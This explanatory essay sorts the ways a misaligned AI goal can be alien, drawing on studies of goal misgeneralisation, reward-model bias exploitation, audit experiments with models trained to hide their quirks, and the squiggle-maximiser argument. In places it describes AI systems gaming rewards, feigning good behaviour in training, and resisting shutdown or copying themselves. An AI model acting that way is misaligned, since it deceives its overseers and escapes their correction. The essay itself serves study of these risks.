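# The ways in which a misaligned AI goal can be alien

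## What does it mean to call an AI's goal alien?

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often warn that a badly trained AI system would have alien goals, meaning goals that look strange to humans. A system's goal here is whatever its behaviour steers towards, even if nothing inside the system represents that goal explicitly. A goal is misaligned if it differs from the one the developers intended. The warning is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about AI far more capable than people. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, predicts that such an AI would steer towards something that seems to us "pointless and alien", with human extinction as a side effect. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it plausible that current methods produce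 tangles of strange drives, but doubts that catastrophe follows as directly as the book claims.

The word "alien" has at least four meanings in this debate. An AI might want something that people can describe but do not care about for its own sake. It might want something people have no concept of. It might care about familiar things in proportions that nobody would accept. Or it might have drives that switch on and off depending on the setting and never form a single goal. Distinguishing these meanings is useful because an argument that works for one can fail for another.

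### How training produces a goal that nobody wrote

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers train the network instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They let it act, score the result, and use a procedure called gradient descent to slightly adjust the numbers so that whatever led to high scores happens more often. In reinforcement learning, the score is called the "reward". No one enters a goal into the system at any step. The reward determines only how the numbers change, and the network need not aim for it.

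*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a network that influence what it does. In one example, a pattern fires when rubbish appears near the centre of a robot's view and triggers a grabbing movement. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the pattern, whether or not it has anything to do with tidiness. The essay calls a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some outcome. This definition is deliberately minimal. It summarises behaviour without claiming that the network contains distinct parts corresponding to motivations, and it covers even a pattern such as "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket after it".

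*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways that training can miss the developers' intention. In goal misspecification, the scoring fails to capture what the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the system can learn a goal that turns out to be wrong outside training, even if the scoring is correct. (Generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on.) The standard example of misgeneralisation is a video game in which the agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin is at the end of the level, so the agent learns to head for the end of the level and keeps doing so when the coin is somewhere else.

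Researchers describe the agent in that game as having a wrong goal, not just a malfunction, because it has not broken down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the phenomenon as competent pursuit of an undesired goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows why competence matters, using the example of a system that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which results are rewarding. If the second model is biased, improving the first makes matters worse, because the system plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

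The end of the level is a proxy, meaning something that went along with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. Training can produce proxy goals because they often fit the training data as well as the intended goal does. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you are being helpful", which fit the same data equally well. It compares trained systems to squirrels, which hoard nuts without understanding winter because evolution could find a hoarding instinct far more easily than a squirrel that plans for its descendants. *The behavioral selection model* gives another reason, which is that the intended motive does not score best where the scoring has flaws. For example, a coding system that cares only about passing correct tests earns less reward than one that also satisfies the mistaken tests.

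This does not make a misaligned goal inevitable. The same essay lists reasons why training may still produce the intended motives. Training never optimises behaviour to the limit, and the intended motive may be easy to learn because of developers' descriptions of the behaviour they want and the human text that the network first learned to imitate. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the selection picture leaves out reflection by the AI itself, which might be the main influence on its motives. It also points out that systems with very different motives can behave identically in training and then act in radically different ways in deployment. Good training scores therefore do not show which goal a system has, and knowing the selection mechanism is not enough to predict how a wrong goal would be strange.

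### Four goals for one hospital

Suppose a hospital trains an AI to help patients recover. The system drafts care plans, orders tests and handles paperwork, staff rate its work, and the ratings are excellent. Four quite different systems could come out of that training. ("Wants", below, is shorthand for what the behaviour steers towards.)

One AI system wants completed discharge forms. In training, patients who got better went home with a completed form, so forms tracked recovery. If this system is free to run a crowded ward as it chooses, it will discharge patients who are still ill. Its goal has *foreign content*, meaning that anyone can describe the goal but nobody values discharge forms for their own sake.

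Another system's goal is a statistical pattern that raised its ratings and has no human name. The pattern might involve the timing of blood tests, the phrasing of nurses' notes and the order in which beds fill up. A researcher might be able to sort cases by how much of the pattern they show and still have no idea what they have in common. This is a *missing concept*, because the system's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world, includes one that humans lack.

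A third system cares about survival and comfort, as any doctor does, but gives up lives for small gains in comfort. This is *strange weighting*, in which each value is familiar but the tradeoff between them is monstrous.

The last system has *context-bound drives*, meaning that its goal changes with the setting. It pursues recovery on the ward but speed in the billing system, where it closes a patient's account before the insurer has approved the physiotherapy that the patient needs. There may be no answer to which of the two is its real goal. Whether such a system counts as coherent depends on which meaning of coherence one uses.

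A formula helps to show where the four cases differ:

U(s, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) fᵢ(s)

Here s is a situation that the system could bring about, and c is the context it is working in. Each fᵢ is a feature of situations that is part of the system's goal, such as how many patients survive, and wᵢ is the weight on that feature. U is the weighted sum of these features. The higher U is, the more the system's behaviour in context c tends towards s.

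| Kind of difference | Part of the formula that changes | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign content | A feature fᵢ, which people can describe but do not value for its own sake | Number of completed discharge forms |
| Missing concept | A feature fᵢ, for which people have no concept | The nameless pattern behind the ratings |
| Strange weighting | The weights wᵢ, relative to one another | Comfort counts for far too much against survival |
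| Context-bound drives | The dependence of wᵢ on c | Recovery counts on the ward, speed counts in billing |

Suppose two AI systems care about the same two things but weight them differently. Let f₁ be the number of patients in a hundred who survive, and f₂ their average comfort on a scale from 0 to 100. Under plan A, 98 patients survive with an average comfort of 60, and under plan B, 96 survive with an average comfort of 65. The first system gives survival a weight of 100 and comfort a weight of 1, so it scores A at 9,860 and B at 9,665 and chooses A. The second gives both a weight of 1, so it scores A at 158 and B at 161 and chooses B, letting two more patients die for five points of comfort. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

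The formula is only notation for this comparison. It can be used even if the AI does not maximise anything and U is not written down anywhere in the network. A system that runs on habits, or on rules such as "never lie to a patient", still favours some options over others, and a feature can be either an outcome or a property of an action.

The list of features includes only those with some weight, because otherwise one could list every conceivable feature and redescribe all four cases as odd weights. A drive that rarely affects behavior is not necessarily context-dependent. *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes a motive that is always present but seldom has anything to act on from one that the system has only in certain contexts. In the formula, the first has a constant weight on a feature that is usually absent, while the second has a weight that changes with context.

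*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) drew some of these distinctions earlier, for rewards. It trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A reward with an ontological error uses different considerations to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by low average speed instead of long commutes. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, such as only motorways, which pushes traffic jams onto local streets. When the reward was average speed, smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped it permanently on the slip road. This raised the average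 speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

They counted a fall in the true reward in one of the four misweighted cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. Nine hand-built examples are too few to establish a rule, and longer training on a misweighted Atari reward also hurt the true score. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every kind of error does equal damage.

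Misweighting corresponds closely to strange weighting, and an ontological error often puts foreign content into the reward. Nothing in the list corresponds to a missing concept, as expected, since an engineer who writes a reward by hand can only use features they can specify. Rewards learned from human ratings don't have this limit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer truly is, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. This is the formula above with two features and fixed weights, and s can be a feature that no one has a name for. Both works describe rewards, though, and a system can learn a goal that differs from its reward, as in the coin example.

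### What "alien" runs together

Even when writers distinguish the four kinds, they can misunderstand each other because they judge strangeness by different standards. Some ask whether a person would want the same thing, and others ask whether the developers intended the system to want it. A goal can be alien by either standard without being alien by the other.

An AI's goal can be one its developers did not intend and still be familiar from human life. The desire for power is a very human motive, and responsible developers do not intend it. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about a future system, includes power and resources among the goals that training might instil, because they are useful for achieving almost any other goal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the character it wants its Claude models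 to have, gives a more everyday example. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this does the user no good, might generalise to caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the user. That motive would also be unintended, but it is familiar from officials who fear blame.

Willing acceptance of shutdown is the reverse case. The constitution asks Claude not to use lying, sabotage or escape to resist its developer's legitimate efforts to pause or retrain it, though it may object openly. It also asks Claude to value this restraint for its own sake. Carlsmith observes that people do not generally take that attitude to their own death or to having their values rewritten, and he takes seriously the worry that such compliance is unnatural for an advanced mind. Askell and colleagues reply, in effect, that a good person in Claude's position would accept oversight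 while nobody can yet verify an AI's values. They may be right, but no person has ever been in that position. A motive can therefore be exactly what the developers wanted and still have little human precedent, so "misaligned" cannot be defined as "unlike us".

Carlsmith uses a third standard, defining "human-like" in a footnote to the essay as built from human-like concepts. An AI that maximised paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would therefore count as having human-like motivations. Elsewhere, the essay ties being human-like to how behaviour generalises. By the footnote's standard, the hospital system that wants discharge forms is human-like and the one that wants the nameless pattern is not. A reader who compares them with human motives would call both alien.

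An alien goal is also different from an alien way of thinking. In introducing its persona selection model, Anthropic describes one common view that AI systems are "alien creatures" whose goals, behaviours and patterns of thought are all fundamentally inscrutable. But an AI could have either one without the other. A hospital system might predict infections by a calculation that no doctor could follow, and use it only to help patients get well. Another might have the alien goal of getting more forms signed, and reason about it step by step in plain English.

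Carlsmith also argues that we should judge whether an AI's motives are alien by how the whole system behaves, and how far that departs from a human-like alternative. Internal circuits that work differently from a brain are not enough to show that the motives are alien. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently recognise cats in some unhuman way, yet they are reliable enough to use. Reassuring evidence needs the same caution. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, mentions research suggesting that AIs think of their own behaviour in human-like terms. If that is right, AIs share some of our concepts, but they may still not want what people want.

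Finally, strangeness comes in degrees. This is clearest for strange weighting. The ratio between the weights given to survival and comfort can change gradually from 100 down to 1 without crossing any natural boundary, and even two conscientious doctors would choose slightly different ratios. Missing concepts look more like a difference in kind, but here too the gap can be small. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that produces honest behaviour throughout training but diverges from honesty in certain other cases. Two people who both value honesty will also disagree about some outlandish hypotheticals while agreeing on nearly all ordinary cases. Whether schmonesty is harmless or dangerous depends on where it diverges from honesty and whether the AI ever meets those cases.

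## How could an AI want things that people understand but do not value?

The best-known example of foreign content is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and cares about nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky first described it on an internet mailing list. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives an exact definition. The AI's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe:

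U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here tⱼ is how long paperclip j exists. A thousand paperclips that last an hour are worth as much to this AI as one that lasts a thousand hours, and the millionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. Of any two actions it has evaluated, the AI takes the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. It doesn't have to find the best possible plan.

GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains why the example uses paperclips. They carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, and nobody is likely to build a machine to maximize them. The example was meant to show that an agent can be very good at reaching its goals without sharing any human values, and that a harmless-sounding goal could be deadly if a powerful enough agent pursued it.

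Yudkowsky later said that in the intended version of the paperclip story, people try to give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary to us. Many readers instead took it as a story about a careless instruction, in which someone tells a machine to make paperclips and it obeys too well. This is why the paperclips became "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes that no one would ever order.

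The squiggles are tiny because such a goal counts them regardless of size. If every squiggle scores one point, a kilogram of metal scores more as a billion small squiggles than as a thousand large ones. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on their size, since a galaxy full of giant clocks that nobody reads would be just as worthless to people.

The thought experiment describes a goal an AI might end up with, but not how training would produce it. One variant suggests one way this could happen. An AI that learned to value smiles because they accompanied happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

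### Learning the proxy instead of the goal

The human taste for sugar evolved this way, according to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Sweetness was a good guide to nourishment until people learned to make junk food. The essay also lists love and friendship among the by-products of evolution, so a proxy can matter a great deal to the creature that has it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gives two conditions for an artificial agent to competently pursue a proxy. Its training must be varied enough to teach real skills, because otherwise it just memorises sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy available to learn. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal. The outcome depends heavily on which of the two is easier to learn, and proxies are often easier because they involve simpler features or give the agent feedback more often.

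Their main demonstration was CoinRun, the coin game from the previous section, where the agent runs rightwards past enemies and obstacles to the wall at the end of the level, even after the researchers have moved the coin. Counting coins alone could hide this failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the researchers had moved it. An agent that moved rightwards at random, jumping or not, got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

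The goals "reach the end wall" and "move right" would both explain this behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right. But the system also has a component called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two components had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

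The same researchers produced other goals, in other games, that people can understand but do not value for their own sake. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to find a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

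A small change in training can sometimes prevent proxy learning. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept relying on location unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large region in training.

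These remedies worked because the researchers had put the coin at the end of the level themselves, so they knew what the proxy was and what to vary. Developers of a larger system have to notice a proxy before they can break its link with the intended goal, and some are things no one would think to check.

### Decimal places, film recommendations and goblins

Language models are vulnerable to this problem because part of their training usually relies on a reward model. This is a second network, trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer, that scores answers in their place. If the reward model scores some feature of an answer more highly than people would, the language model can earn reward by producing that feature.

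In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such quirks, and four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They first trained it on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models. They then collected several of its answers to each of many ordinary prompts, scored each answer by how many relevant biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They excluded five of the biases from this second stage by removing every example to which any of the five applied.

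The resulting behaviour is peculiar. In one sample conversation, the model explains photosynthesis, gives a plant's efficiency as 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds", and ends by recommending documentaries. In another, it says that July has 31.0 days. It also gives countries' populations in brackets and encourages people to vote.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how far the effects of training spread by writing 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five used in the preference training and five held out. The training made the model exploit both groups more often. The model had read about the held-out biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them, so a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain the increase there, while separately rewarded habits would not. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them with low-scoring ones, did not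 generalise in this way.

There was also some evidence from inside the network. The researchers used a tool that breaks the network's activity into components, and found one component that became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or exploited several other biases. It also responded to the documents describing the biases, which suggests that the model had connected them. But in the original model the same component responded to chemistry and computing text, so its activity does not reliably indicate a wish to please the grader.

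The experiment shows that a language model can learn such a goal and extend it to new cases. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, because the documents gave the model the idea of reward-model biases. The model might also have formed an idea from the documents of how an AI like itself behaves, and the later training might have made it act that way more consistently.

One case did arise in ordinary training, though it is barely a goal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that it checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin"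 above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses.

OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness, but it unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures as a proxy. The reward applied only to the model's Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the model wasn't using that personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which it reused the model's answers as training examples. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins.

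All of these quirks can be stated in plain words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for more by having a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model that anyone can download, often favours answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content. Because their method searches among descriptions, it could not have found a bias that no one can describe, so their results can't show what share of the errors in reward models have foreign content.

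A quirk can be hard to find even when one sentence is enough to describe it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted 14 describable behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its quirk. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool, which tried many varied prompts on the model, raised this to 58.0%. The researchers had trained the models not to confess, so quirks that a model has no tendency to hide may be easier to find.

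### Compressing a goal until little is left

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument, without endorsing it, for how a very capable AI might go from a messy set of goals to one as simple as filling the universe with squiggles.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph no longer needs to remember every pixel, and a scientific law replaces a long table of observations. On this view, AI systems will face strong pressure to represent the world in simpler terms as they become more capable.

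A goal is simpler if an agent can score each part of the world separately and add up the results. It is also simpler if it has no complicated limits. For example, "fill everything within reach with squiggles" is simpler than "fill this room with squiggles" because it doesn't need the concept of a room, with all its borderline cases. The simplest goals would therefore tend to favour having as much of some small pattern as possible, everywhere.

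If the pressure to compress applies to goals as well as beliefs, a capable AI would drift towards goals of this kind. Training might not prevent this. An AI that openly pursued squiggles would score badly, but one that understood it was in training might behave well in order to be trusted later. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on its final goal, so training could keep simplifying the goal without lowering the score.

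Utilitarians are a human parallel, because they replace many values, such as honesty, dignity and kindness, with the single aim of maximising welfare. Some would fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith notes that the paperclip maximiser closely resembles this kind of utilitarian, but prefers a different arrangement of matter.

Each step is open to objections. For example, compressed knowledge can be slow to use. In principle a chemist could work out chemistry from physics, but doing so every time would be far too slow, and even a very capable AI would save time by keeping the details. It would probably organise its knowledge better without storing any less of it, as a park ranger does after learning about evolution. This weakens the pressure towards simplicity but does not remove it.

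Goals may also not be under the same pressure as beliefs, because evidence can correct a false belief but does not correct a goal in the same way. However, an AI with many goals would constantly face conflicts and borderline cases, and settling them by a consistent principle would already simplify its goals.

Another difficulty is that a goal can get a shorter description without becoming simpler. Suppose an AI has to pick a whole number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it then learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal more briefly, but it still wants the same thing. The usual reply is that some goals have to change when concepts change. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth, and then learned that the earth is round, would have to settle for something else, such as visiting the poles or going into space. This shows that goals can change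 as understanding improves, but not that they simplify towards squiggles.

The most serious objection is that an AI has reason to protect the goals it already has. If it cares about many things, becoming a squiggle maximiser would be a disaster by its own standards, and greater intelligence would only help it foresee and prevent this. The argument relies on an AI that behaves well in training for the sake of its long-term goals. Such an AI would have to protect those goals from its developers while letting simplification erode them. That could happen if it had no control over how training changed it, but then the argument needs an AI that understands training well enough to behave strategically, yet cannot influence the result.

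The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues is at most a mild example of compression, since one aim seems to account for dozens of separate habits. But the aim of scoring well with a reward model is nothing like a squiggle, because it is as untidy as the reward model's preferences. Proxy learning is therefore much better supported than compression, though the goals it has produced so far are far less extreme.

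### Wanting a saucer of mud

People who want paperclips usually have papers to hold together. The paperclip maximiser has no further purpose for them, and some philosophers would doubt that it really wants paperclips. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when we ask what for, insists that it isn't for anything. She argues that we can't make sense of this as a want until the person tells us what seems desirable about the mud. It would be enough to say that the mud would be pleasant to have.

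Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), describes a man with a strong tendency to turn on radios whenever he sees that they are off. He does not want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn argues that such a tendency gives the man no reason to turn radios on. The CoinRun agent is much like this man, because it keeps moving right even after it has passed through the wall and there is nothing further to reach.

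If these philosophers are correct, an AI with foreign content might not want anything in the full sense that people do, but this would make little difference to what it did. Quinn's man would still turn on your radio, and if he were clever enough he would get past a locked door to do it. A goal, in the sense used here, does not need an intelligible point. Anscombe also held that the most basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it.

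Whether an AI keeps a goal such as making squiggles might depend on what else it values. A person who noticed a compulsion to turn on radios would probably try to get rid of it, because it would interfere with other things they care about, such as sleep. An AI that could examine its own goals might likewise try to get rid of the squiggle goal, depending on how much it interfered with other things the AI valued. A pure squiggle maximiser values nothing else, so it would have no reason to object to the goal.

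It could also matter for how people should treat such an AI. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. A tolerant society would leave them alone, and Carlsmith thinks we should give some weight to what others value even when it seems meaningless to us. The sect is an easier case than the AI, though, because its members presumably enjoy their paperclips, and Anscombe would accept enjoyment as the point of wanting them. If an AI has only a bare tendency, like that of Quinn's man, it is harder to say what it loses when someone takes its paperclips away.

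## Could an AI have a goal that people have no concept for?

One of the four hospital systems steered towards a pattern in its ratings that nobody could name. That could mean several things, some much more worrying than others.

Sometimes people have a concept for a goal but no word for it. English has no noun for patients who arrive in the rain and leave in sunshine, but one sentence describes them, and a hospital could forbid its AI to favour them. The goal of favouring these patients is only a case of foreign content that has no name.

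Other concepts take work to acquire. A physicist in 1850 probably could not have said, in the terms of the day, exactly what physicists have meant by "mass" since relativity, but students learn it now. If an AI's goal involved a concept like this, people would lack the concept only until someone learned it.

There may also be concepts that no human could ever grasp, as Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Someone with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old will never understand general relativity, and there could be beings who understand things that the rest of us never could. If an AI had a goal based on such a concept, people might notice what the AI tended to bring about, but they could never say what those results had in common.

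There are no sharp boundaries between these grades. For example, a concept might have a plain English description of ten million clauses, each easy to understand, but nobody could hold the whole description in mind.

### Alien content and alien metasemantics

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data. It finds a crucial factor and gives a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high atmospheric pressure as examples. The factor might be an undetected disease, in which case people would only need to name it. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so badly that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for. In that case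 the AI has alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express.

Even then, people know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have the factor, as people do with an ordinary adjective. With enough examples, they might learn to sort things the same way. A more radical case is a map-making AI that is free to redesign its own methods. Its maps might come to mix distances with dates and political relations, using symbols that mean nothing on their own, until nobody could read them or even recognise them as maps.

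An AI that writes fluent English could still have alien content, because it might be using our words to express something else. Cappelen and Dever also ask what gives its words any meaning. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, perhaps because a chain of uses leads back to him. Metasemantics is the study of facts like this, which make words and thoughts mean what they do. An AI has an alien metasemantics if its words and thoughts get their meaning from different kinds of facts than ours do. For example, what "snow is white" means when the language model GPT-3 writes it might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text.

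Alien content and alien metasemantics can occur separately. Two hospital AI systems might both aim at recovery, although quite different facts make that true of each. A system with alien metasemantics can therefore have an ordinary goal, but that goal is harder to identify because the usual ways of working out what a person means may not apply.

Not every theory of meaning is believable, however. Suppose someone says that a pet rock is telling us it's snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals fixes meaning. Cappelen and Dever reply that we should ask what meaning is for. In people, it helps us explain actions and judge whether they were reasonable. The position of quartz crystals doesn't help us do anything comparable with rocks. But if an AI guides an economy, facts about how it simulates markets and how markets react to it could plausibly fix what its outputs mean, since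 those facts help us assess how well it does its job.

### Communicating across the gap

Translation needs the same content on both sides, so it can't reach alien content. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other approaches.

The first, which they call bridging, is to find content of our own that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand the speaker well enough. Doctors might likewise settle for a familiar category that covers most of the cases the lifespan AI picks out.

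The other approach, which Cappelen and Dever call integration, is to acquire the alien concept. Suppose people coin the word "gloobish" to mean "has whatever feature makes the AI's red light flash". They can use the word at once, but they understand no more than before. To acquire the concept, they need "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because they rely on people who can tell the difference. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people could rely on an AI in the same way. Doing so may involve respecting what the AI knows, and an AI may not be a suitable object of respect or may not know anything.

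Bridging is risky with goals because people might mistake the concept in an AI's goal for the nearest human one, as they might mistake Carlsmith's "schmonesty" for honesty.

An AI can also lack a concept that people have. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If an AI has no concept of injury or harm, nobody can give it that law as written. Cappelen and Dever would look for one of the AI's own concepts whose content depends partly on facts about human flourishing, and build the rule from that. This is a reasonable research aim, but they don't explain how to tell whether an actual network has such a concept.

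### How deep does the strangeness go?

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks the lifespan example is not very alien. He compares it to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. This is a bizarre way to sort things, but "grue" is still an adjective. Eklund reserves "alien" for differences in structure. A language might have no names or adjectives and build its sentences from other kinds of parts, or it might have nothing that could be true or false.

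A language's appearance can be misleading about its structure. The string "mortal senile wise" might just mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, even though a language made up of such strings looks alien. An AI's sentences might also look like English but have a different structure, because AI systems learn language by general methods and humans may not. Eklund offers this only as speculation, and points out that a general learner could also learn the structure that English actually has.

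Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason to think otherwise. This is some support for the possibility, but it doesn't make training likely to produce one.

For goals, the shallow kind of strangeness may matter more. Suppose the hospital's AI wants patients to be "settled", where a patient is settled if they recover before the new wing opens, or lie heavily sedated after that. All the training took place before the opening, so this goal fits the ratings as well as recovery does. People can describe the goal in one ordinary sentence, but it would be disastrous for patients once the wing opened.

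### Davidson's argument against wholly alien concepts

Some philosophers think there is a limit to how different concepts can be. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that can't be translated into ours at all.

He starts by treating languages that can be translated into one another as sharing a conceptual scheme. A different scheme would then belong to a language whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. But we don't understand "true" independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a theory of truth for a language must deliver, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence. If we couldn't translate a language at all, we couldn't say what it would mean for its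 sentences to be largely true.

Imagining a go-between doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that she can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have to know that she really is translating, and if her reports made no sense to us, we would begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

Davidson then considers languages that we can translate in part. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, they may have misjudged where its mast is, or they may use the word "yawl" differently. We decide by seeing which explanation fits better with everything else they say, and this works only if we assume they are right about most things. The same holds for any speaker, so however strangely someone talks, we never have to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

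Davidson still accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent word or phrase in another, as long as the languages share enough for us to locate the gap. The lifespan AI is such a case, since we know that it is talking about patients, birds and weather. Another critic, Hernández Iglesias, objects in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that if all languages had to be mutually translatable, we could not explain how people learn languages or how languages evolve. A toddler's language can't express general relativity, but a toddler can grow up to learn it. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI having concepts that people lack but could learn with effort.

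Cappelen and Dever give two reasons for thinking that translation could fail more widely. First, we might recognise that an AI was sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its sorting. Second, Davidson's method works by attributing beliefs and desires, which AI systems may not have. The second reason is much weaker for an AI that plans, because its plans give an interpreter a lot of evidence. It also fits badly with the main claim of their later book, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and goals, although the book repeats the reason almost word for word.

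Whether there could be concepts that no human could grasp is harder to settle. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. Saying that no such concepts exist goes further. Nagel took Davidson to be an idealist, someone who thinks that whatever exists must be conceivable by us, but Edward (2009) argues in *Nagel on Conceivability* that we have reason to reject this reading. If Edward is right, Davidson's view allows that an AI could have a goal no human could grasp, but not that anyone could identify it.

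People might still find out that an AI had *some* goal. If it copied itself to other machines, collected money and prevented anyone from switching it off, this would be good evidence that it had one, even if nobody could understand any of its reasoning.

### Which concepts are likeliest to differ?

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, expects the answer to depend on the type of concept. An AI seems fairly likely to share our perceptual concepts, such as "dog", "table" and "round". It might first learn to recognise dogs by some confused method, but as it improves there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are much less stable. Our concept of a dog has changed little since ancient Greece, while our fundamental physics has changed completely, and a very capable AI would probably invent physics and mathematics that we don't have.

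The third type is specialised concepts, which people make up for a particular purpose. Nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn if chess didn't exist. An AI with its own activities would presumably invent concepts for them, and people who didn't share those activities would have no reason to have the concepts.

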